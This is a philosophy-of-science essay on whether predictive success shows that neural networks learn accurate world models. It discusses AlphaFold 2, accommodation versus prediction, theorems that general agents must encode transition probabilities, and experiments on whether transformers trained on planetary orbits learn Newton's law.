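Kieval's solution is to look at what the designers built into the network. AlphaFold 2 includes operations that push its estimated distances towards obeying the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 4 from a third, the first and third cannot be more than 9 apart. Kieval argues that a constraint like this gives scientists some reason to think that the network's inner workings track the structure of real proteins, even if nobody can interpret them, whereas a general-purpose network gives them less reason to think so.

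This seems right as advice about which networks to trust. But the constraint is only evidence of accuracy, and a general-purpose network that learned the same geometry from data would be just as accurate. We could also infer more from its success about what it had learned, because nobody had built the geometry in.

### The argument in probabilities

Rowbottom and his colleagues state their 2024 argument for AI systems that scientists use to make predictions. Let S mean that a system is successful, and A that it accurately represents its target. Let F be the statement that a certain share of all such systems are successful. The argument is then:

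1. P(S | A and F) is high.
2. P(S | not-A and F) is low.
3. So P(A | S and F) is high.

They include F because, as Dawid and Hartmann showed for theories, the overall success rate can be used to estimate the base rate. The argument differs from the one about theories only in that it replaces approximate truth with accuracy and no longer mentions theories.

They do not put numbers on the premises for AlphaFold 2, but its design suggests why they find those premises plausible. The system first compares the new protein with related ones, which tend to fold in similar ways, and with proteins whose shapes scientists already know. It uses the comparison to form a rough hypothesis about which amino acids end up close together, then refines it step by step. If the hypothesis is accurate, the final shape probably will be too. If the hypothesis systematically broke the rules of geometry, it would be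 hard to explain why the final shapes are so often right to within the width of an atom.

Rowbottom and his colleagues reject the alternative explanation that AlphaFold 2 succeeds because DeepMind trained it on a large database of known proteins. They argue that training explains how DeepMind came to have a successful system, but not why that system succeeds. A system with exactly the same weights would predict just as well if it had appeared on DeepMind's servers without any training. Leplin answered van Fraassen's selection explanation in much the same way.

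They claim only that the argument is as good as the one about theories, so that either both are sound or neither is. An anti-realist could therefore argue that if it is absurd to think that every successful network contains an accurate picture of its subject, then perhaps we should not think this about every successful theory either.

The comparison may make the AI argument look stronger than it is, though, because premise 2 is harder to defend for networks. A network has millions of adjustable weights, and developers often test it on data very similar to its training data. An inaccurate network that relies on a shortcut can easily pass such a test. Suppose that 90% of accurate networks succeed and that 60% of all networks do. If 10% of inaccurate networks succeed, a successful network has a 94% chance of being accurate. If 50% of inaccurate networks succeed, the chance falls to 38%.

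On the other hand, these rates should be easier to measure for networks than for theories. Researchers can train a thousand networks on a task they fully understand, look inside the successful ones, and count how many are accurate, whereas they can't rerun the history of physics a thousand times.

### From activations to explanations of networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a wider range of successes, including recognising images, playing Go and writing code. They argue that these would be miraculous if the activations and calculations inside networks did not roughly correspond to things and laws in the world. They conclude that the activations of a successful network represent real things and that its calculations amount to an approximately true theory of its task.

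This claim is stronger than the conclusion about AlphaFold 2, which leaves open what form the accurate representation takes. A list of impressive results would not be enough to support it, because we also have to know how often networks succeed in other ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

They then apply the same argument to researchers' theories about networks. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds two numbers by a certain series of steps. If her account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and changing those activations has the effects she expects, it would be surprising if the network worked in some quite different way.

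This second argument is much more convincing than the first. The researcher can measure and change every number in the network, which no physicist can do with the inside of a star. She can also check premise 2 directly, by making up false explanations and seeing how many of them pass her tests. If she succeeds, she has learned how the network works, but she still has to find out whether its workings match anything in the world.

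### Accommodation by training

Pizzochero and Ratti object that all these arguments rely on a kind of success that networks hardly ever have. Rowbottom and his colleagues count a system as successful if it makes novel predictions. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer about a photograph that was not in the training data is usually not a prediction in White's sense, although it looks like one, rather than an accommodation, because nobody built the network to give that answer.

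Pizzochero and Ratti's reason is that training selects a network for the patterns in the data and not for individual answers. They take their notion of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can be sent as 900 bits, one for each dot. If the picture shows five evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter message is enough, and for Dennett the pattern is real because it allows this shorter message. Training similarly finds a compact rule that connects inputs with outputs. If a new input contains the patterns on which the network was trained, they argue, training has already selected the network to get that input right.

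They illustrate this with a network they trained to detect breast cancer in small pictures of lymph node tissue. All the training pictures came from one Dutch hospital. They tested the network on other slides from that hospital and on 34,904 pictures from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous picture a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

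A new picture from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training pictures, some from cancer and some from the hospital's way of staining. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore count a correct answer about it as pure accommodation. A picture from the second hospital shares only the cancer patterns, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would require a picture that shares no patterns with the training data, and the network could be right about such a picture only by luck.

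To measure where an answer falls between these extremes, they use the 512 activations just before the output. They treat each picture's activations as a point, scaled to lie at distance 1 from the origin, and find the k training pictures whose points are nearest. If the distances to these are d₁, …, dₖ, the prediction score is:

(d₁ + … + dₖ) / (k√2)

A score near 0 means that, to the network, the picture is almost identical to some of its training pictures, while a score of 1 would mean that it has nothing in common with any of them. With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21. The network also tended to be less confident about pictures with higher scores, even when it was right.

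Pizzochero and Ratti then tried a much larger network, ESM-2, which has 650 million weights and fills in missing amino acids in proteins. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that curators had added to a database in 2026 and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. ESM-2 filled in 5,583 of them correctly, and the median score for these was 0.17, again with k = 10. They acknowledge that most new entries in the database are relatives of old ones, so a newly added protein can still be similar to proteins in the training data.

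They conclude that the no-miracles argument faces a dilemma. If success requires novel predictions in the strict sense, then even accurate networks almost never succeed, and premise 1 is false. If any correct answer about a new input counts, then success is no miracle, because training explains it. They think success under a distribution shift, such as the move to another hospital, makes it more likely that a network has found the pattern researchers care about. But since they regard even this success as mostly accommodation, they don't think a realist can base a no-miracles argument on it.

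### Whether any reliable predictor could meet the standard

The standard for pure prediction seems impossible to meet. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to say where Jupiter will be next year because its future motion follows the same pattern as its past motion. This forecast is pure accommodation under the criterion for networks, although nobody has yet seen Jupiter there. Every reliable method depends on new cases having something in common with old ones. Pizzochero and Ratti say that a correct answer is luck when there is nothing in common, so no reliable success can be a pure prediction by their definition.

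They consider a version of this worry about general relativity. Einstein's data already reflected how gravity works, so his prediction that the Sun bends starlight might seem to be an accommodation too. They reply that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from the data he used to fit the theory. One was the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The part of his result that came from such principles counts as prediction. Networks have only general-purpose constraints, so nearly everything they get right about a new input comes from patterns in the training data.

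The difference is real, but it isn't as sharp as Pizzochero and Ratti suggest. The equivalence principle also rests on data, including Newton's pendulum tests with different materials, and some networks are built using knowledge of their subject. DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 around the geometry of molecules and the evolution of proteins, so by Pizzochero and Ratti's reasoning, part of its success should count as prediction. A clearer difference is that Einstein's theory explained a planet's orbit and then gave correct results for a new kind of question, about light, while the cancer network is used to answer the same question about every picture.

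A separate problem with the prediction score is that it measures distance with the network's own activations. A network that has learned to ignore staining will give similar activations to similar tissue from either hospital, so pictures from the second hospital will get low scores. The results fit this explanation. With k = 1,000, the median score for correct answers was 0.18 on new pictures from the first hospital and 0.19 on pictures from the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence of accommodation, but we would also expect it from a network that accurately represents cancer and leaves out how the slides were stained. Newton's law likewise applies in the same way to the Moon and a falling stone, and this is not considered evidence against the law.

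Training also explains success better at the first hospital than at the second. It would explain good results at the first even if the network relied heavily on the staining there. It explains good results at the second only if the network picked up something that cancerous tissue at both hospitals has in common. The AI argument is meant to establish something close to this, at least in the version with quasi-representations, which Pizzochero and Ratti compare to real patterns.

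Their objection is therefore strong against realists who rely on tests with familiar data, but much weaker against those who rely on success under a distribution shift. Success under a larger shift is stronger evidence, and this shift was limited, because both hospitals used the same two dyes and all the slides came from breast cancer patients in the Netherlands. The score of 0.94 makes it unlikely that the network depends mainly on one hospital's procedures, but it could still depend on something the two hospitals share and a third does not.

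Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also starts from Dennett's patterns but judges networks more favourably. On this view, networks often capture real patterns, but in a "fractured" form. A network may consist of many fragments that each work in their own area, and its internal quantities may not match those a scientist would use. In one of Freeborn's examples, a small network learned the shape of a landscape from many sample points. The landscape has a peak, a crater and regular ripples, all described by a short formula. The network approximated it with flat pieces joined at their edges, and the fit was close within the sampled area. But the ripples in the formula go on forever, and a network with a limited number of flat pieces cannot continue them, so it must go wrong far enough outside that area.

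## From success at many goals to an accurate world model

Freeborn's network was trained only to match a landscape inside the sampled area, so its training did not penalise errors elsewhere. Agents, which are systems that choose actions, can likewise succeed with models that are wrong about things their task does not test. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each parcel it carries from a lorry to a shelf. It needs to predict how parcels and floors behave, but its model of the building could be completely wrong about what happens when someone opens the fire door.

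DeepMind made deliberate use of this in MuZero, a program published in 2020 that plans its moves in Go, chess and video games with a model learned from experience. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, likely outcomes and good moves, but not how the board or screen would look. In the same year, Christopher Grimm and colleagues called a model "value-equivalent" to an environment if planning with either one gives the same estimates of future reward for a chosen set of strategies and ways of valuing outcomes. They showed that fewer models qualify as that set of strategies and valuations grows, until only the correct one is left. In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating strategies unlike those it had learned from.

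We can also measure how little information about the environment a single task requires. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reports that in an environment with n states and m actions, the best policy for one reward contains n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, just enough to name one action for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of how such an environment changes requires 1,900 independent probabilities.

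*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) argues that a system loses nothing in principle by predicting the reward directly, without a world model, though the argument does not compare networks of the same size. A world model computes its predictions from the information it receives, so a decision based on them can't be better than the best decision that information allows. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an accurate model of anything beyond that task.

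### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the situation changes when an agent can achieve many different goals. They define a world model narrowly, as a set of estimates of transition probabilities. A transition probability, P, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A floor plan with the robot's position marked on it would not be enough, because it does not predict what the robot's actions will do. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures some, but not necessarily all, aspects of an environment.

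The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. We can string simple goals together into a sequence and offer the agent a choice of sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by completing ten simple goals in order or find an engineer and report the fault. This goal has a depth of ten.

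The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

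### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a warehouse has a door that sticks, and a robot that pushes it gets through with probability 0.3. We don't know this figure, so we offer the robot two goals:

- raise your left arm, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times
- raise your right arm, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times

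The robot has to return to the door after each push, but it has no time limit. Since it can always get back eventually, its best possible chance of achieving either goal depends only on the door. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen, so we don't need to watch its later actions.

| k | Chance of getting through at most k times | Chance of getting through more than k times |
|---|---|---|
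| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As we increase k, an ideal robot raises its right arm for k up to 2 and its left arm from 3 onwards. From this switch, we estimate that the probability is 3/10. We can repeat this for every other state, action and outcome.

A less capable robot sometimes chooses the wrong goal, but only when the two chances are similar. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely goal only if that goal is at least half as likely as the other. The robot could therefore choose either goal when k is 2 or 3, so it could first raise its left arm at 2, 3 or 4. Our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4, and more pushes would narrow the range.

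### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two to the depth of the goal, one for returning to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first action adds one more, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. If P is 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at this depth must encode P to within about 0.11. With a failure rate of 0.9, the margin is about 0.32.

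Such an unreliable agent must still have learned something, because an error in P matters more when a goal involves more attempts. At depth 5,001, even a failure rate of 0.9 leaves a margin of only about 0.03. These figures are upper limits, and for a nearly ideal agent the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the depth is 51 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts as impossible, or as three times as common as it is. To guarantee an error below 0.001, the agent would have to succeed at goals about 22,000 steps deep. An agent can therefore be very capable by this standard and still have a bad model of the accidents we most want it to avoid.

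Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. Suppose each of two buttons turns on a lamp with the same probability, and the agent's goal is to have the lamp on at the next step. Either button is an ideal choice, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that the choices of an ideal agent with only immediate goals place no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to compare actions with one another, whereas the robot at the door has to compare a probability with a number of successes that we chose.

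### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They offered agents a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. At our door, for example, an ideal agent would prefer three failures in a row (a chance of 0.34) to one success (0.30), but one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices alone show that the chance of success is between 0.28 and 0.32.

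The researchers trained ten agents on random actions for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience helped throughout, but deeper goals made little difference beyond a depth of 50. At that depth, the procedure had probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned, and the remaining errors came from the agents themselves.

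All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than they need to be. But each agent planned its actions with an explicit learned model. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that we can recover a model from an agent's choices when we know the agent has one. It does not test whether an agent built without an explicit model would acquire one.

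### What the theorem adds to the inference from success

The no-miracles argument for AI relied on the doubtful premise that inaccurate systems rarely succeed. Under the theorem's assumptions, and for the kind of success it describes, they never do. An agent whose choices don't encode the transition probabilities to within the stated margin can't have achieved all the goals at the required rate. The base-rate objection therefore no longer applies, because when inaccurate agents have a success rate of zero, Bayes' theorem implies that every successful agent is accurate, however rare accurate agents are.

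The remaining uncertainty is whether a real system is successful in this sense. The proof needs success at one goal for each value of k and each transition, though not at every possible goal. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 attempts per goal, that is about 50,000 goals in a tiny world. Someone who has tested an agent on a few hundred goals has to assume that it would do as well on the others. As with Newton's mechanics, the safety of that assumption depends on whether the tests were varied enough to reveal different mistakes.

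We also can't easily check the condition directly. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, and to calculate the best possible chance of getting through the door at most three times, we need to know how often the door opens. We could count the robot's successes, but by then we would have seen enough pushes to estimate the probability ourselves. The theorem is therefore more useful for finding out what an agent has learned than what the world is like.

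Its conclusion is also weaker than scientific realism, and a constructive empiricist could accept it. The agent sees every state of the environment, so the model only has to predict observable states from other observable states and actions.

Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. By the theorem's definition, even an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal encodes a world model, because we could work out the transition probabilities by looking for where the listed action switches. An astronomer could similarly work out the length of the lunar month from a table of tides. Li and colleagues saw no point in saying that a table of moves contains a model of noughts and crosses, and they would presumably object here too. If the agent is a neural network, the information must be somewhere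 in its activations, since these determine its choices, but a simple probe might not be able to read it.

Still, this result establishes more than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is famous for the claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, under its proof, a policy counts as a model even if it gives the same action in every state. A thermostat stuck on would therefore count as a model of a house cold enough to need constant heating. Their theorem requires the policy to contain correct information about what would happen after different actions.

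### Agents that fail at some goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the requirement that one failure rate should hold for all goals. They consider agents that base each action only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than ideal, then for any failure rate between 0 and 1, it does worse on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. This does not contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But it means an agent's overall failure rate may mostly reflect a few hard goals that have little to do with what it usually does.

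Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They select goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and prove that an agent that does well at these goals must accurately encode the transition's probability. An agent can then model some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly.

They illustrate this with an agent that had explored only part of a 625-state maze. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent usually took nearly the shortest route to the key and then to the door, but it often went round in circles when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. An observer who saw only the first task might have concluded that the agent had an accurate map of the maze.

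Their test can confirm that an agent has a transition probability right only if the tester already knows that probability or has a good estimate of it. This is feasible in a simulator but not in an environment that nobody understands. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, its choices alone are not enough to identify its model. If it fails at a set of goals, we can always invent a different environment in which the same choices would count as successful, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it has a wrong model or plans badly with a correct one.

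*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement differently, assuming only that the agent's average failure rate is low. This is closer to how people test AI systems, and it still limits the average error in the transition probabilities. But some possible error remains however deep the goals are, whereas under Richens and colleagues' condition it shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, even if the failure rate is high. For example, if the average failure rate is 0.1, Nayebi's guaranteed limit on the average error never falls below 0.1. This makes sense because an agent can have a good average while being badly wrong about a small part of its environment.

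### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise will choose the better goal half the time, which is enough for a failure rate of 0.5 or less, but we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. The limit on the error is also higher. For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, it rises from about 0.11 to 0.19.

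Cifuentes also proved that runs of successes and failures, like those in the experiment, are enough to recover the probabilities. For agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues. The competence condition is therefore more plausible, because the agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals, and simpler ones.

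The extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe is less convincing. If our robot were blind and had no sense of touch, it would still eventually push the door ten times by moving at random, even though it couldn't tell when it had done so. It would still need the right probability to choose the right arm at the start. The theorem therefore holds, but only because the goals refer to the true states of the environment and allow unlimited time. Cifuentes points out that if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing can be ideal without encoding any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

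Nayebi's results for such environments use goals about observations, which seems the more natural choice. Here we can't infer the true transition probabilities from a low failure rate by itself, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Even the probabilities of the observations may remain unknown. Suppose an agent wins a bet if it correctly predicts whether a light will come on. It will bet that the light will come on whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9, so we can't tell from its bet which is correct. We can narrow down the chance by letting the agent choose between this bet and lotteries with known chances of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery, we can infer that the chance is between 0.7 and 0.8.

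Nayebi also proves that success can require memory. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that looks the same whether or not it is locked. If the robot saw someone lock the door, it should bet against getting through, and if it saw someone unlock the door, it should bet on getting through. A robot that treats the two cases alike will do badly in at least one of them. But the robot needs this memory only if one of its goals depends on whether the door is locked. An agent need not track differences that never affect its success, so we need to know which goals it has achieved before we can infer what it must have learned.

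### New environments and causes

An agent that succeeds at many goals in one environment may still fail when the environment changes. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that an agent that keeps performing well under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that produces its data. Like the later theorem, this result holds regardless of how the agent works or how it was trained.

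Success in changing environments requires more knowledge than success at many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent's environment includes rain and wet streets. To achieve its goals, the agent may need to predict how often the two will occur together after each of its actions. It can do this without encoding whether rain wets the streets or wet streets bring rain. But if the city starts washing its streets at night, an agent that has to judge from a wet street whether it has been raining will make mistakes unless its model represents rain as causing wet streets and accounts for the washing.

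This gives some mathematical support to the idea that success under a distribution shift is stronger evidence than success on familiar data. But the result requires good performance under many shifts, and the cancer-detecting network was tested under only one, from one Dutch hospital to another. It could have learned to ignore differences in staining without learning anything about what causes cancer.

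An agent can know perfectly what each action tends to do and still be unable to answer some causal questions. In an example adapted from Nayebi, a hidden fair coin decides whether a lamp comes on. In one world, the agent's two buttons have no effect. In the other, the first button leaves the coin's result alone and the second reverses it. The lamp comes on half the time in both worlds, whichever button the agent presses, so the agent could not tell from any record of success which world it is in. But if the agent presses the first button and the lamp comes on, the worlds differ in what would have happened had it pressed the second. The lamp would still have come on in the first world, but not in the second.

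## Whether models that predict planetary orbits learn Newton's law

No record of success distinguishes the two lamp worlds. Kepler's and Newton's accounts of the planets are a more natural example of different pictures that fit the same record. In Kepler's account, each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun, and takes longer to complete a larger ellipse. Newton explained this motion by a force. A star of mass m₂ pulls a planet of mass m₁ at distance r with force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, and his laws of motion imply that the planet follows an ellipse. The same force explains the tides and falling stones, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover. Researchers can therefore train a network on orbits alone and check whether it has learned anything about forces.

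### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the Sun. They ignored the planets' pull on one another. They recorded the planets' positions once a week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half.

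They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun in each direction, so that each position became a pair of bin numbers. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next pair, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The model predicted the planets' positions very well, even for solar systems that were not in the training data. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

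### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways rather than others. Suppose we show a network 100 orbits, each labelled with a number computed from the planet's speed. Many rules fit 100 examples, but a network that already tracks speed should quickly find the right one and then give the same number to two planets with the same speed on differently shaped orbits.

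Vafa and colleagues built 100 small tasks of this kind. The correct output in each was a different weighted sum of the quantities that determine the motion in Newton's mechanics: the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses. They retrained a separate copy of the transformer on each task and compared the copies' answers on new orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the Newtonian quantities directly. If the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, its answers for two orbits should have been similar whenever the oracle's were. But it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

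The probe can give a positive result. In a toy world where an agent steps left and right along a line with only two positions, networks did well, though they did worse as the number of positions rose to five. (Vafa and colleagues also found weak results for the board game Othello.)

The comparison with the oracle was a little unfair, however, because the oracle received each planet's mass and the transformer had no way to work it out. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, since the star pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet also takes more force to move. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other. They also gave it two correct answers for each orbit before testing it on the rest, but the results were still poor.

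### The false laws of gravitation

They also retrained the original transformer to output the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points as training data. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they retrained it to output only the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two points from each of 1,000 others. They then applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula that fits some data, to its answers at other points in those 1,000 systems. They did this for five random samples of points and got five formulas:

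| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these don't include distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples.

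Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That seems too strong. All five samples came from the answers of one retrained network, which computes a single function. If five samples of that function give five unrelated formulas, the most likely explanation is that none of the formulas describes it well. The second formula is hardly a law, because it is practically constant at 0.54 when masses are in solar units and every simulated planet has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The experiment does show that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law.

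Three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a smaller version of the test. Each was given the positions in five solar systems and the size of the force at about 2% of the points, and had to predict the force at the other points. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. They had been trained on a great deal of text about physics, including Newton's law, but this was not enough for them to apply the law here.

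### Bins, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to three features of the transformer and its training. The first is the bins. The network starts with a random list of 768 numbers for each bin, so those numbers don't reflect that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear probe of these lists for a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. (R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters.

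In smaller experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the force, because the force depends on distance. But the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have recovered much of what the initial lists left out.

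Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the network the coordinates themselves, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network uses its own predictions to make further ones, small errors in continuous coordinates build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With suitable noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

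The third feature is how far back the network can look. If we measure positions at short intervals Δt, Newton's mechanics gives the next position from the last two:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² **r**(t)/r³

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, r is its distance from the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third adds the star's pull. A network given a hundred earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

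Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and used linear probes to look for the quantities in Newton's and Kepler's accounts of orbits. The Newtonian quantities were the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian quantities were the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is.

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
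|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with intermediate memory limits gave intermediate results. The networks with longer memories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. If we had chosen the network that predicted best, we would therefore have chosen one that represented the force less accurately.

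This is good evidence that a network's design affects which picture it learns, but the Newtonian result depends on a simplification. Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data had the same value of GM, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied. A network then needs at least three positions to work out the strength of the star's pull, because two give only the planet's velocity. A network limited to two could not have predicted these orbits accurately.

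Other researchers have recovered Newton's law by building in more physics. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes networks in which each body sends the others a list of numbers that represents a force. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for these numbers. Pablo Lemos and colleagues got Newton's law of gravitation this way from thirty years of solar system data, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. Human scientists have needed such help too. Freeborn points out that Kepler assumed that the planets follow simple geometrical paths around the Sun.

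### Whether retraining destroys what it tests

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the probe itself. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and used a linear probe to look for the force. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits with physical settings outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
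|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Internò and colleagues argue that the network contained information about the force and that retraining erased it. After retraining, the activations that had changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but just as much about mass. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, whereas the original data covered a wide range of masses. They think that such narrow data made the network more likely to lose what it had learned. The forces that the retrained network predicted for Jupiter pointed roughly away from the Sun.

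Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of an exploding star, a linear probe of networks that had predicted the explosion badly gave a correlation of at most about 0.2. After retraining, the same networks reached 0.71, evidently because they had learned the answer in the process.

So a probe that retrains the network is poor evidence of what the network contained before. But Vafa and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a network adapts. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one of them says that a model useful to science should be able to "adapt to any possible task". A student who has memorised Newton's law but can't use it in a new problem fails such a test, and the result is informative even though the student knows the law.

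Internò and colleagues also haven't shown that the transformer learned Newton's law. Their correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the R² of about 0.9 that Liu and colleagues got for the force from the long-memory network they classify as Keplerian. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their own probe, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a term made of sine functions. A simpler formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), implies a force that grows with distance. The probe did badly on Venus, and for Uranus its estimate of the force's size was off by about 70%.

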